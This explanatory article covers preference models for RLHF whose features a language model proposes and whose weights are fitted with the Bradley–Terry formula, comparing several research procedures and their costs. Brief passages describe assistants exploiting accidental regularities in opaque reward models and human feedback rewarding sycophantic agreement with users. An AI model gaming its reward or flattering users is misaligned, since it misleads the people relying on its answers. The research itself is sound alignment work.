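# Preference models whose features a language model proposes and whose weights are fitted to data

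## What is a preference model with named features, and why let a language model name them?

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options a person will choose. Companies that build AI assistants collect human judgments about pairs of answers, train a preference model to reproduce those judgments, and then adjust the assistant until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preference model is usually a large neural network that outputs one number per answer. A smaller family of models instead describes each answer by a few properties stated in words, such as "gives concrete steps", and learns from people's choices how much each property counts. In newer models of this family, a language model also proposes the properties.

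### Preference pairs and the single score

Both kinds of model learn from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same request and a label that records which one somebody preferred, but not why. If one answer is both longer and more accurate than the other, a single pair doesn't show which difference led to the preference, and real answers differ in far more than two ways.

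The neural network starts out as an ordinary language model. Engineers attach a "scalar head", a last layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number r, and then tune the network on preference pairs. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In it, the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

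p(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) sets out the standard formulation of training, which adjusts the network's parameters to minimize the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, where r is an answer's score. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the two scores are equal. A pair with tied scores contributes 0.69 to the sum, while a pair in which the chosen answer leads by 2 contributes only 0.13. The network can use any property of the text that helps to produce such a lead.

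A score means nothing on its own, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and a reader learns little even from comparing two scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining reward models, includes an example in which one answer scores 3.609 and the other −3.125. Under the formula, that gap means a probability of about 99.9% that the first answer is preferred. A reader can't tell from the two scores whether the gap comes from correctness, layout or length.

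A neural network of this kind, which outputs one preference score and has no named features, is called an opaque reward model. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) criticizes such models on two grounds. People overseeing the model cannot easily tell which factors drive its scores. The model may also have picked up accidental regularities in its training data, and an assistant that developers train heavily to raise its score will learn to exploit those regularities.

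*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) traces the problem to the data, which show what someone chose but not why. A student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably liked the small classes. Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, but no human observer would think that was the reason. A standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause, and the paper's experiments used 4,096 numbers to represent each option.

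Even opaque reward models can be analysed. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, argues that these networks are in several respects easier to analyse than text generators because they have only one output number to explain. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on top of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate components, so that users can adjust the weight of each one. Unlike models with named features, which start from descriptions in words, these approaches start from patterns inside a network, and somebody still has to work out what each pattern stands for.

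### The same formula with named features

A feature is a property of an answer, stated in words, that takes a number for each answer or pair. Papers also say criterion, concept or attribute. The numbers usually come from a language model in the role of scorer. Write f(A) for the list of feature scores of answer A. Each feature also has a weight, a number fitted to preference data that expresses how strongly the feature moves the predicted choice. Replace the network's score r(A) with the weighted sum w·f(A), and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

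p = σ(w·(f(A) − f(B)))

The difference vector, f(A) − f(B), is the first answer's feature scores minus the second's. Some researchers have the scorer produce it in one step. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) turned each preference pair into statements such as "response A is more truthful and less empathetic than response B". That statement becomes +1 for truthful and −1 for empathetic, and a tie on a feature becomes 0.

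A made-up example with three features shows the arithmetic. Answer A gives concrete steps and is longer than answer B. Neither cites sources.

| Feature | Weight | A | B | Difference | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concrete steps | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| cites sources | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| long | −0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |

The last column adds up to 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the model gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. The weight on sources doesn't affect this prediction because neither answer cites any, and equal feature values cancel out. If B did cite a source, the sum would fall to 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0 and the prediction to 50%. If A kept its steps but were the same length as B, the prediction would rise to 69%.

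An opaque reward model could output the same 0.62, but the table shows how this number was calculated. A reader who thinks length should not count against an answer can dispute the weight on length.

### Where the features come from

The features in the table have to come from outside this arithmetic. Researchers have taken them from human experts, from a language model given only a description of the task, and from a language model given preference data.

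Expert-written lists give the developer the most control, because only properties that someone has approved can influence the score. Go and colleagues wrote 13 features, including positive ones such as specificity, factuality and readability, and negative ones such as "biased", "repetitive" and "too-long". Writing features by hand takes labour, and Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) describe it as expensive and often infeasible in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*.

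Experts also tend to write down broad features that they already expect to matter. According to *RewardExplainer*, existing explanations of reward models typically use predefined attributes such as correctness, clarity and informativeness. Broad features can predict well but explain little. For example, when Go and colleagues fitted their model to a dataset of helpfulness judgments, with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the feature with the largest weight was "helpfulness", which nearly restates the label.

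A language model can list features in seconds from a description of the task. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a general description of the domain, news article recommendation, and asked for ten relevant features. One was whether the article discusses science. Each user then answered a series of comparison questions, and a Bradley–Terry model estimated that user's weights from the answers. Making the list requires no preference data, so this method suits a new domain or a new user.

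But such a list reflects what the language model associates with the topic. The features may not vary among the articles at hand or cover what this reader cares about. Handa and colleagues name the fixed feature list as a limitation of their study, and suggest that a later system could add features when its uncertainty grows. Users can find it hard to notice gaps in coverage before they see real examples. In one condition of the same study, GPT-4 chose the comparison questions without formal optimisation. Participants at first felt that these questions covered their preferences well, but rated the coverage significantly lower after seeing the real articles in the test.

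The remaining option is to show the data to a language model, the proposer, and have it suggest candidate features. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) had a language model identify concepts that separate chosen from rejected answers across eight domains. The proposer need not see the labels. Arnaudo and colleagues ask a language model how two items differ, and Wojtowicz and colleagues ask for reasons to choose each option. With or without labels, the features come from actual comparisons, so they are more likely to fit the domain, including in ways no expert would have thought of.

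This takes many more calls to a language model, but the shortcut of showing a model many texts at once and asking for their distinguishing features works badly. Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 job application letters with known properties built in, gave GPT-5.4, a strong model, either the whole set or samples of it, and asked it to list the distinguishing features. The lists missed some of the properties and merged others.

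Having a language model propose the features also uses up data. A fair test of the finished model requires held-out preference pairs, which were used neither to propose features nor to fit weights, so any pair the language model reads when proposing features can't be used for testing.

The more serious risk is that a language model asked for a reason will usually give one, whether or not the material supports it. In *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024), people judged explanations of how two categories of images differ. They rated human explanations as the most accurate, followed by GPT-4's and then those from an older automated system. When GPT-4's explanations were poor, it was mostly because they included concepts unrelated to the images. The researchers suspected that the model had added these to reach a quota of seven concepts. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the study is weak evidence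 of how often current models do this, but a prompt that demands a fixed number of features still encourages padding.

### From scoring features to proposing them

The present approach grew out of two papers from October 2023. In one, Go and colleagues described what they called a compositional preference model. People wrote the features, a language model scored each answer on them, and a logistic regression learned the weights. The regression had 14 coefficients, one for each of the 13 written features and one for answer length, while the conventional reward model in the same experiments had 3 billion parameters. The small model compared well in their tests. They closed by proposing that language models be used to "not only score, but actually discover the component features" behind human judgments.

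Sharma and colleagues had already used part of this approach to study why AI assistants flatter their users and whether human feedback rewards it. They had one language model, Claude 2, brainstorm features, merged those with similar meanings into about two dozen, and had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on each. They then used logistic regression to relate these comparisons to the human labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not the strongest in every variant of the analysis. A model that gives only a single preference score could reward the same flattery, and nobody could tell from the score alone.

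Later work took up the suggestion. Calderon and colleagues automated the whole process of turning answers into weighted concepts. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied one procedure to moral dilemmas, films, wines and answers from language models. Arnaudo and colleagues used their own procedure to look for what makes an argument persuasive in online debates.

### Vocabulary from the language model, weights from the data

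These systems differ in many details but share a division of labour. The language model supplies the vocabulary, and the data supply the weights.

Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that when language models explain a choice in text, they reliably give sensible reasons that fit the domain. The bare Bradley–Terry model lacks this common sense. Knowing what might matter is a different skill from knowing how much it matters to particular people, and for the second the evidence favours fitting the weights to data. When Handa and colleagues gave GPT-4 and their small statistical model the same record of a user's answers, the statistical model predicted the user's later choices better. Users' own rankings of the features by importance also predicted their choices poorly.

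The same split allows two faults. One is the invented feature, which papers often call hallucinated. Suppose the proposer adds "friendly tone" to the three features of the example. Perhaps none of the answers has a friendly tone, or some do but the people who chose did not care. Or perhaps the scorer has been counting exclamation marks, so the name does not match what the scores measure. In the first two cases the data can help, because a constant or irrelevant feature gets no useful weight, at least when there are enough pairs. The mismatched name is harder to catch. If exclamation marks do sway people, the feature will get a substantial weight and improve the predictions, but readers of the model will wrongly attribute the effect to friendly tone.

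The other fault is a missing feature, a property that influences the choices but is not in the model. If we remove "cites sources" from the example and leave the other weights as they are, the model changes its prediction for the earlier case in which B cites a source and A does not. The full model gave A and B even chances, but the reduced model still gives A 62%, and a reader could not tell from its two remaining rows that anything is wrong. Fitting can shrink the weight of an irrelevant feature, but it cannot add a feature that nobody proposed.

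## How does a language model turn preference data into candidate features?

Fitting only assigns weights to features that have been proposed, so the list of candidates limits what the fitted preference model can explain. Procedures for making this list differ mainly in what they put in the language model's prompt. The prompt may contain two texts or a thousand, may or may not mark the preferred answer, and may focus on pairs that an earlier model got wrong. Every procedure also has to deal with duplicates, because a language model that reads hundreds of pairs will give the same property many different names.

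To compare the procedures, suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool sweater. Answer A gives four numbered steps and warns that hot water shrinks wool. Answer B is longer and friendlier, explains why the pigment clings to the fibres, and recommends a dry cleaner. The person who asked prefers A.

### Asking why the chosen answer won

Calderon and colleagues told the proposer, Gemini-1.5-Pro, which answer won in each pair. They collected 800 preference pairs in each of eight domains, including food, travel, legal advice, software and safety. They used half of the pairs in each domain to propose features and kept the other half for fitting and testing. They ran the proposer separately on each domain, because a property that decides between two recipes may be irrelevant to a legal question.

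The language model first reads a tenth of a domain's requests, five at a time, and lists the subdomains and tasks they involve. The researchers keep the most frequent ones, at most ten of each, and the model tags every request in the domain with those that apply. In the food domain, the subdomains included baking and nutrition, and the tasks included recipe suggestions and troubleshooting. For each domain, a program then draws 300 batches of five pairs. The pairs in a batch may share a subdomain, a task, both or neither.

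Working in batches makes a feature less likely to describe a quirk of a single pair, because the feature has to account for five pairs. Grouping five requests of the same kind may also reveal features that matter only for that kind.

The prompt for each batch gives the shared subdomain and task, with instructions to list ten features that could explain the user's choices. Each feature needs a one-sentence description and a name that covers a single idea ("structure", not "structure and organization"). The question varies at random. Some prompts include both answers and the question of why the user preferred the chosen one. Others include only chosen answers, with the question of why the user chose them, or only rejected answers, with the question of what was wrong with them. The stated aim was variety, and questions about rejected answers also seem more likely to bring up faults. For example,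 if the question is why the user rejected answer B, a proposer might produce a feature for sending the reader to a professional instead of answering the question.

In early trials, the proposer kept suggesting the same general virtues, such as helpfulness. The researchers therefore listed ten of these by hand, including clarity, accuracy, empathy and safety, and in half of the batches told the proposer to suggest something completely different. The procedure runs automatically, but it relies on this manual correction.

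Ten features from each of 300 batches makes up to 3,000 names per domain, or up to 24,000 in all. To merge duplicates, a program first reduces each word to its stem, so that "relevance" and "relevancy" both become "relev", and flags any two names that share a stem. A language model then decides whether the flagged names mean the same thing. Under the prompt's strict definition, they do only if any answer would get the same score on both. The merge keeps whichever duplicate appeared in more domains, or in more batches if the domain counts are tied.

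After merging, 624 features remained. Of these, 75 came up in at least half of the domains, and the researchers call them shared. The rest belong to particular domains, from 58 for legal advice to 151 for UltraFeedback, a general collection of AI answers.

The stem check greatly reduces the number of calls to the language model, but it misses duplicates that have different stems. "Helpfulness" and "usefulness" have no stem in common, so the language model never compares them. Both appear among the shared features in the finished models, as do "accuracy" and "factuality". Anyone interpreting the weights has to remember that such pairs may measure nearly the same thing.

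In the last step, the language model reads up to five of the descriptions that different batches produced for a feature and writes one definition in a fixed form that states what high and low scores indicate. For specificity, a high score indicates detailed and precise information, and a low score indicates vagueness. This definition is the only information about the feature that the scorer later receives. If the batches used one name for two different ideas, the definition will either cover only one of them or mix the two.

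### Does the proposer use the labels?

Calderon and colleagues have some evidence that marking the winner in the prompt makes little difference to the proposed features, although it ought to make them relevant to winning. In a preliminary experiment, they replaced the human labels with the choices of another language model, Gemini-1.5-Flash, and the vast majority of the proposed features stayed the same. Their two explanations are that the two sets of labels often agree and that the proposer may make little use of the labels and simply describe what is in the requests and answers.

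The first explanation accounts for only a little. In the same study, Gemini-1.5-Flash matched the datasets' own labels only about 65% of the time, counting ties as half, so many pairs must have received a different label or no clear one. If the proposer had relied on the labels, the features should have changed more than they did. However, the researchers never completed a proper comparison, because scoring a second set of features would have cost too much.

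If the labels do matter so little at this stage, hiding them from the proposer does little harm. It also makes the proposer less likely to give a false reason for a choice when, say, the person with the wine stain just clicked on the shorter answer.

### Describing two items at a time

Arnaudo and colleagues show a language model two items, but not the outcome, and ask it how the items differ. For each difference, the model first cites a short piece of evidence in the text, then names the property, describes it in a sentence, and identifies which item shows more of it. They provide no list of properties to choose from and forbid names that combine two properties.

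For the wine pair, the output might look like this:

| Evidence | Property | Shows more of it |
|---|---|---|
| four numbered steps | procedural detail | A |
| "hot water will shrink it" | risk warning | A |
| account of how pigment binds to wool | causal explanation | B |
| sympathetic opening line | warmth | B |

A prompt that asked only why A won would push the proposer towards the first two rows. The unlabelled prompt also yields properties of the losing answer, which can matter just as much. For example, if people dislike long explanations when they're in a hurry, a preference model needs a feature for causal explanation so that the fit can give it a negative weight.

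The researchers told the proposer what kind of decision was at stake, but not how it went. For online debates, they asked for differences that bear on persuasion, and for cover letters, they asked how the letters differ as applications for a particular job.

The debates came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changed their mind. The researchers took 300 exchanges, each made up of a post and a reply, and compared each with 40 others, for a total of 6,000 comparisons. They never compared two replies to the same post. GPT-5.4 mini named between seven and eight differences per comparison on average, which produced 45,894 mentions in 17,724 different phrasings.

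A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then grouped the phrasings that had at least ten mentions, using a description and a count for each. In the cover-letter version, whose prompt is typical, the instructions are to group by meaning and not to merge two properties just because strong applicants tend to have both. Anything that fits nowhere goes into a group called "Other". A program then checks that every phrasing appears in exactly one group, with its name copied word for word, to catch any entries the model dropped or made up.

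The debates produced 45 groups. Some described the original post, which is the same for both replies and so cancels out of the difference vector. The researchers removed these groups, along with "Other" and one stray label, which left K = 29 features, such as "counterexample use", "analogical reasoning" and "confrontational tone". A statistical model then turned the same comparisons into scores and classified 16 of the 29 features as reliably measured.

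Arnaudo and colleagues didn't rely on a numerical measure of similarity to merge phrases, because recovering every property they had planted in their test letters required a merging threshold so high that an unusable number of near-duplicates remained. A language model that reads the descriptions can merge duplicates that share no words, which the stem check misses.

The cut-off for rare phrasings is a weaker point because it comes before the merging. If twelve comparisons mention a warning about damage in twelve different wordings, each wording counts once and falls below the cut-off, although the property as a whole would pass. The researchers had a version of this problem when they applied a similar method to student essays. With a cut-off of five mentions, some properties looked less common across AI judges than they were, because the judges phrased them in many ways, so the researchers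 lowered the cut-off to three.

### Why small comparisons can work better than one long prompt

When a single prompt contained all the cover letters, the language model missed some of the planted properties. Arnaudo and colleagues adopt the usual explanation, that language models get worse at using their input as it grows longer.

Repetition probably also helps. The prestige of an applicant's former employer came up in only 7% of the comparisons between cover letters, but across 4,000 comparisons that is about 300 mentions, which is plenty for the grouping step to detect. With a single long prompt, the model has only one chance to list this property, which competes with every other difference among 200 letters.

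The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 a random sample of 40 letters 27 times and merged the 27 lists. This recovered no more of the planted properties than one prompt with all the letters, so the benefit seems to come from asking about a specific difference between two texts, not from using smaller prompts. Most of the advantage in recovery remained when the researchers kept the features from the pairwise comparisons but had a language model score them directly, without the statistical model, which supports the same explanation.

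The debates are a less artificial test. To produce an alternative list of features, GPT-5.4 read 1,504 replies in a single prompt of about 860,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and named 42. This list was longer than the list of 29 from the comparisons but predicted persuasion less well. Presumably some of the 42 features described real differences between replies that were unrelated to persuasion.

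This evidence comes from one research group and mostly from one family of models. A language model also wrote the letters with the properties deliberately put in, so each property was there to be found. Comparing two texts also doesn't reveal what they have in common. This matters less for a preference model, because a property that both answers always share cancels out of the prediction, and one that only some pairs share will show up in other comparisons.

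### Proposing features for the pairs the model gets wrong

Both procedures so far collect all their candidates before fitting a model. Another approach is to fit a model with the current features, find the pairs it gets wrong, and ask the proposer for features that are missing. Suppose the current features are length and warmth, both with positive weights, and the model wrongly predicts that people will prefer answer B to the wine question. Given this pair and the two existing features, the proposer could plausibly suggest numbered steps or the warning about hot water.

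*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to describe how two language models differ in style and which differences users like. In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 requests with both models' answers, five requests at a time. For each batch, it names five to ten axes along which the answers differ and describes the low and high ends of each axis, such as formal and friendly. A summarizing step then merges the axes and keeps those that come up most often.

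Two other language models then judge where the answers fall on each axis. The researchers discard axes on which these judges agree too little or on which the two models under study hardly differ on average. A logistic regression uses the remaining axes to predict which model wrote each answer. The researchers return the misattributed answers to GPT-4o and ask for axes that are not yet on the list. After three to five rounds, new axes no longer reduced the errors by much.

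So errors about authorship, rather than preference, guide the search. As a result, the search made the features better at telling the models apart but no better at predicting what people liked. On conversations in which users had compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, the final features identified the author 80% of the time and predicted the user's preference 61% of the time. Ten features that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the data reached 72% for authorship and also 61% for preference.

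The filter can discard features that a preference model needs. If both language models give numbered steps equally often, the feature "numbered steps" averages out to zero and Dunlap and colleagues would drop it, even if every user prefers the answer that has them. That's reasonable for a tool that compares two language models, but someone who wants to explain preferences would have to remove this filter and collect the errors of the preference regression instead.

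But preference errors are a worse guide to new features than authorship errors, because people may choose carelessly or disagree with each other, while which model wrote an answer is a matter of fact. A model with 61% accuracy gets 39% of pairs wrong, including some that no feature could explain.

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, raise a different objection to earlier methods that show the proposer misclassified examples. A prompt has room for only a few of these examples, so the proposals rest on a small and unusual sample. Prompts can now be much longer, but the results with long prompts above suggest that adding more examples doesn't fully solve the problem.

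Their own method works with a concept bottleneck model, a predictor that can use its input only through a short list of named features. It starts with a list of K features and improves it by replacing one at a time:

1. Drop one feature from the list.
2. Show the proposer a random part of the labelled data, for example half, and ask for candidates to fill the gap.
3. Have a language model score the examples on the candidates.
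4. Use the rest of the data to decide whether a candidate should replace the old feature.

The decision in step 4 follows a formula. Let R be the probability of the held-back labels under the list with the candidate, divided by their probability under the list with the old feature. Both probabilities also take account of the labels that the proposer saw. In the basic version, with one candidate, the method accepts it with probability

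α = min(R, 1)

If the candidate makes the held-back labels more probable, R is above 1 and the method always accepts it. If the candidate makes them half as probable, the method accepts it half the time. Occasionally accepting a worse candidate keeps the search from getting stuck on a list that no single replacement would improve.

Even a small effect on each label can make the ratio decisive, because the probabilities of independent labels multiply. Over 500 held-back examples, a candidate that makes each label 1% more probable gives R = 1.01^500, or about 145, while one that makes each label 1% less probable gives about 0.007 and will almost certainly be rejected.

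Showing the proposer only part of the data is a compromise between showing it none and showing it all, two options that Feng and colleagues consider and reject. If the proposer sees no data, most of its suggestions are irrelevant and the search wastes time rejecting them. If it sees all of the data, no independent data remains for checking its suggestions. In their derivation, the acceptance probability then becomes 1, so the method would accept every proposal.

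The search produces one list of features at each step, and the model averages the predictions from these lists. A feature that appears in most of the lists has more support than one that appears in a few. The paper also proves that, under some technical conditions, the search settles on the features that predict best as the amount of data grows, even if the proposer's suggestions are poor. This result concerns the limit of unlimited data, so it gives little assurance about results from a few hundred preference pairs.

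Feng and colleagues developed the method to classify single items, for example to predict whether a patient will return to hospital. It adapts easily to preference pairs, because the difference vector can replace an item's scores. But the held-back data influences which features are kept, so a fair test of the finished model needs separate pairs.

### Written principles without weights

In some methods, a language model reads preference data and produces only text, either principles or a scoring guide, which another language model then applies to new answers. *Auto-Rubric* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is one such method. Arnaudo and colleagues describe it as using AI judges' explanations to write guidelines that account for existing scores and preference labels.

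From the wine pair and others like it, such a method might extract "prefer answers with steps the reader can follow", which favours A, and "prefer answers that explain the cause", which favours B. The principles don't specify which takes priority, so the language model applying them has to choose, and no one can look up how it made the trade-off. With fitted weights of, say, 0.9 for steps and 0.2 for explanation, A scores 0.7 higher, and the preference model gives it a 67% chance of being preferred.

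Fitting also shows whether people like a property at all, which can depend on the task. When Dunlap and colleagues fitted weights to their ready-made list, humour and emotional expression were associated with preferred answers in writing tasks but with rejected answers in science and programming, so a principle that recommends humour would suit only the writing tasks. Logical rigour mattered most in science and programming and hardly at all in writing.

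A principle in words can include a condition, such as "use humour if the request is playful", which a single weight cannot express. A weighted model needs separate features for such conditions, or separate weights for each domain. Principles also don't require scoring the training pairs or fitting a regression, which makes them attractive to someone with only a few dozen examples. But someone still has to choose which principles to keep, and unless they check them against the labels, they are choosing by how plausible the principles sound.

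### What each procedure costs and how fine its features are

The table shows what each procedure might produce from the wine pair. The outputs are invented, in the style of the features the papers report.

| Procedure | What the prompt contains | Shows which answer won? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | this pair and four others, often of the same kind | yes | "actionable advice" |
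| Arnaudo and colleagues | two answers | no | "procedural detail", "risk warning", "causal explanation", "warmth" |
| Dunlap and colleagues | five pairs, with answers sorted by the model that wrote them | no | "structure: from flowing prose to numbered steps" |
| Feng and colleagues | part of the data, plus the features already in use | yes, for that part | "Does the answer warn about damage?" |
| Written principles | preference pairs or explanations of them | usually | "prefer answers with steps the reader can follow" |

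Scoring features is often much more expensive than proposing them. Dunlap and colleagues make four proposal calls per round, because each call covers five of the 20 requests. But they use two judges and show each judge every pair in both orders, so scoring ten features on 1,000 pairs requires 40,000 judgments. Calderon and colleagues made 2,400 proposal calls over the eight domains, but they also report that scoring was the most expensive part of their project, which cost about 2,000 dollars in total.

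Arnaudo and colleagues paid 3.45 dollars to find features in the 200 cover letters. That includes the scores, because the comparisons that suggest the features also measure them. Using one long prompt followed by cheap scoring cost 0.26 dollars. These sums can't be compared directly with the 2,000 dollars, which covered several rounds of experiments with older models and much more data.

Replacing features one at a time avoids scoring hundreds of candidates that will never be used. With five features and five passes through the list, Feng and colleagues need 25 replacement steps. These steps have to run in sequence because each depends on the one before, whereas thousands of pairwise comparisons can run at the same time.

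Held-out pairs are even more necessary when the prompt includes preference labels. Features proposed without labels can be reused to explain the choices of different people. Features proposed from labels can also be reused, as when Calderon and colleagues proposed features from the datasets' own labels and then fitted separate weights for AI judges and opaque reward models as well.

The instructions for merging features largely determine how specific they are. Calderon and colleagues remove a feature only if it would get the same score as another on every answer, and end up with hundreds, many of them broad virtues such as "expertise". Arnaudo and colleagues tell the model not to split a property into its facets, and get a few dozen, though they still got both "side-project initiative" and "side-project ambition" from the cover letters. No level of detail is a natural place to stop, as Feng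 and colleagues illustrate with smoking status, which one could narrow to whether a patient has quit or widen to substance use in general.

Dunlap and colleagues warn that repeating their procedure can produce different features. When Arnaudo and colleagues resampled their comparisons and repeated the grouping, the number of features that passed their reliability check mostly fell between 16 and 22. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent from the data.

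A narrow feature is easier to check against the text, but fewer pairs can be used to estimate its weight. It is easy to tell whether an answer "warns that hot water shrinks wool", but that feature would apply to almost no other pair in the data. "Helpful" applies to every pair but explains little. "Warns about damage" falls between the two, and might come up often enough in household questions for a regression to show whether people care about it.

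## How is each feature measured?

The Bradley–Terry formula can use a feature such as "warns about damage" only if each answer or pair has a number for it. This number usually comes from the scorer, which is an opaque neural network. A reader can follow the arithmetic from the feature scores to the prediction, but not the computation that produced those scores.

Readers can still check a judgment such as "this answer warns about damage" against the answer itself and dispute it, but they can't check in the same way whether the answer deserves a preference score of 3.609.

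### Verdicts, ratings and repeated comparisons

Calderon and colleagues measured the same features in two formats, verdicts and ratings. For a verdict, Gemini-1.5-Pro reads the request, both answers and the feature's definition, then outputs 1 if the first answer fits the definition better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they fit equally well. For a rating, it reads one answer at a time and scores it from 1 to 7, and a program subtracts the second answer's score from the first's.

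Arnaudo and colleagues scored online debates both with ratings from 0 to 10 and with repeated comparisons. For the comparisons, the scorer compared each item with several others on every feature, and a separate Bradley–Terry model for each feature turned the wins and losses into scores. The formula is the same as for preferences, but here an item wins by having more of one property, such as warmth.

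The table shows the formats applied to the two answers about the wine stain, with invented results for warmth. The last row assumes that all the other answers in the comparisons are equally warm.

| Format | What the scorer reads in one call | Result for warmth | Entry in the difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A and B | B is warmer | −1 |
| Rating, 1–7 | A or B alone | A gets 3, B gets 5 | −2 |
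| Repeated comparisons | A or B, and one other answer | A wins 6 of 16, B wins 11 of 16 | −1.3 |

A verdict ignores the size of the difference, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a far warmer one. Ratings keep the size, but they only work if a score of 5 means the same in every call, even though the scorer never sees the other answer. A detailed scale helps. For the artificial cover letters, GPT-5.4 wrote a description of every point on each scale. On the scale for academic degrees, a bachelor's earned 2, a master's 3 and a doctorate 4. Such descriptions are harder to write for warmth, and Arnaudo and colleagues note that writing them may require human knowledge of the data.

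Ratings of different features also tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because the scorer forms a general impression of the text. One of the cover-letter prompts explicitly forbids this. For the debates, the researchers estimated how many uncorrelated dimensions the scores spanned, where fewer dimensions mean more overlap. The scores for sixteen features spanned about eight dimensions when they came from repeated comparisons, but only six or seven when they came from ratings.

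Repeated comparisons cost more than ratings because they take more calls. Rating 200 cover letters takes 200 calls, while comparing each letter with 40 others takes 4,000. Scoring a new debate reply took 16 comparisons or one rating. The researchers used only ratings for their list of 42 features because comparisons would have cost too much. If each answer appears in only one preference pair, however, comparing the two answers costs no more than rating both. Neither study found that using comparisons instead of ratings made much difference to how well the features predicted choices.

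### Zeros for irrelevant features

The number of calls also grows with the number of features. Calderon and colleagues put at most 20 definitions in a prompt because the scorer made more errors with longer lists. UltraFeedback, the domain with the longest list, had 226 features, including the shared ones. Scoring all of them on one pair would take 24 calls, at 20 features per call and with each call repeated in the opposite order.

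They therefore added a cheaper step, in which a language model reads the request and the list of features and picks out the relevant ones. The scorer rates only these, and a program sets the others to 0. For the wine question, the step would presumably drop "recipe modification" and keep "risk mitigation".

The language model uses only the request to decide which features are relevant. If it judges humour irrelevant to the question about wine stains, humour gets a 0, even if one answer opens with a joke that annoyed the person who asked. In the difference vector, this 0 is indistinguishable from the 0 for two answers judged equally funny.

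### Position bias

Language models that compare two texts often favour the one in a particular position. When Calderon and colleagues had AI judges pick the better answer overall, swapping the order of the answers changed the result in 10% to 30% of cases. They expected the same problem with single features, so they ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a 0 if the two verdicts disagreed. This doubles the number of comparisons and turns some small but real differences into ties.

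Arnaudo and colleagues instead put the items in random order and estimated the position bias as a number β, which they add to the score difference. If two items are equal on a feature, the first wins with probability σ(β). For GPT-5.4 mini on the cover letters, β was 0.005, which is practically no bias. In another experiment, four language models judged which of two student essays was better overall, and β varied in sign and reached 2.6 in absolute value. With a bias of that size, one of two equally good essays would win 93% of the time just because of its position.

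Because the order is random, the scores change little if the estimate of β is somewhat off. Each letter took part in 40 comparisons and came first in about half of them, so the bias helped it about as often as it hurt it. When the researchers estimated a separate β for each feature, the values differed significantly, but using them changed the typical score by 1% of that feature's spread. When a preference pair gets a single verdict, however, there are no other comparisons to balance the bias.

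### A model of what the scorer mentions

In the cover-letter experiment, the features and their scores came from the same comparisons, so the scorer had no list of features to go through. For each pair and feature, the score was 1 if the scorer mentioned the feature and favoured the first letter, −1 if it mentioned the feature and favoured the second, and 0 if it didn't mention the feature. About 65% of the 84,000 scores for the final 21 features were 0.

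Arnaudo and colleagues model these results in two stages. Every letter has an unknown score on every feature, and Δ is the first letter's score minus the second's. The first stage gives the chance that the scorer mentions the feature:

P(mentioned) = σ(f(Δ) + γ), where f(Δ) = log(2 cosh Δ)

The function f is a smooth version of the absolute value. It grows with the size of the difference, whichever letter is ahead. The number γ, which each feature has for itself, represents how readily the scorer brings up that feature in general. The second stage gives the chance that the first letter wins, provided the scorer mentions the feature:

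P(first wins, if mentioned) = σ(Δ + β)

Multiplying the two gives the probability of each result:

P(1) = σ(f(Δ) + γ) · σ(Δ + β)

P(−1) = σ(f(Δ) + γ) · (1 − σ(Δ + β))

P(0) = 1 − σ(f(Δ) + γ)

For "Python experience", the fitted γ was −2.05. With β rounded to 0, the formulas give:

| Δ | Scorer mentions it | First letter wins, if mentioned | Result is 1 | Result is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 80% |
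| 1 | 28% | 73% | 21% | 72% |
| 3 | 72% | 95% | 69% | 28% |

The last column shows that the scorer is almost three times as likely to leave out Python experience when the letters are equal as when they differ by 3. A single omission is therefore only weak evidence that two letters are similar, but repeated omissions bring their estimated scores closer together.

How much an omission counts also depends on γ. The scorer mentioned AI experience in 61% of comparisons but the prestige of the applicant's employer in only 7%. Without a separate γ, the model would treat the frequent omissions of employer prestige as evidence that the employers were all about equally prestigious.

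A program then finds the scores, the γ values and the β that make the observed results most probable, subject to a small penalty on the squared scores. The penalty also centres each feature's scores on zero. For 200 letters and 21 features, the program estimates 4,222 numbers.

The researchers tested both stages on comparisons left out of the fit. The first stage reduced the squared error by about 7% and the second by about 55%, compared with a forecast that used only each feature's average rates. So silence helps, but most of the usable information comes from which letter wins. The first stage's forecasts were also too close to 0% and 100%.

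The paper includes a proof that the estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of items grows. The proof covers only one feature at a time and requires every pair of items to be compared, so it doesn't apply to an experiment with 40 comparisons per letter.

### Which features have usable scores

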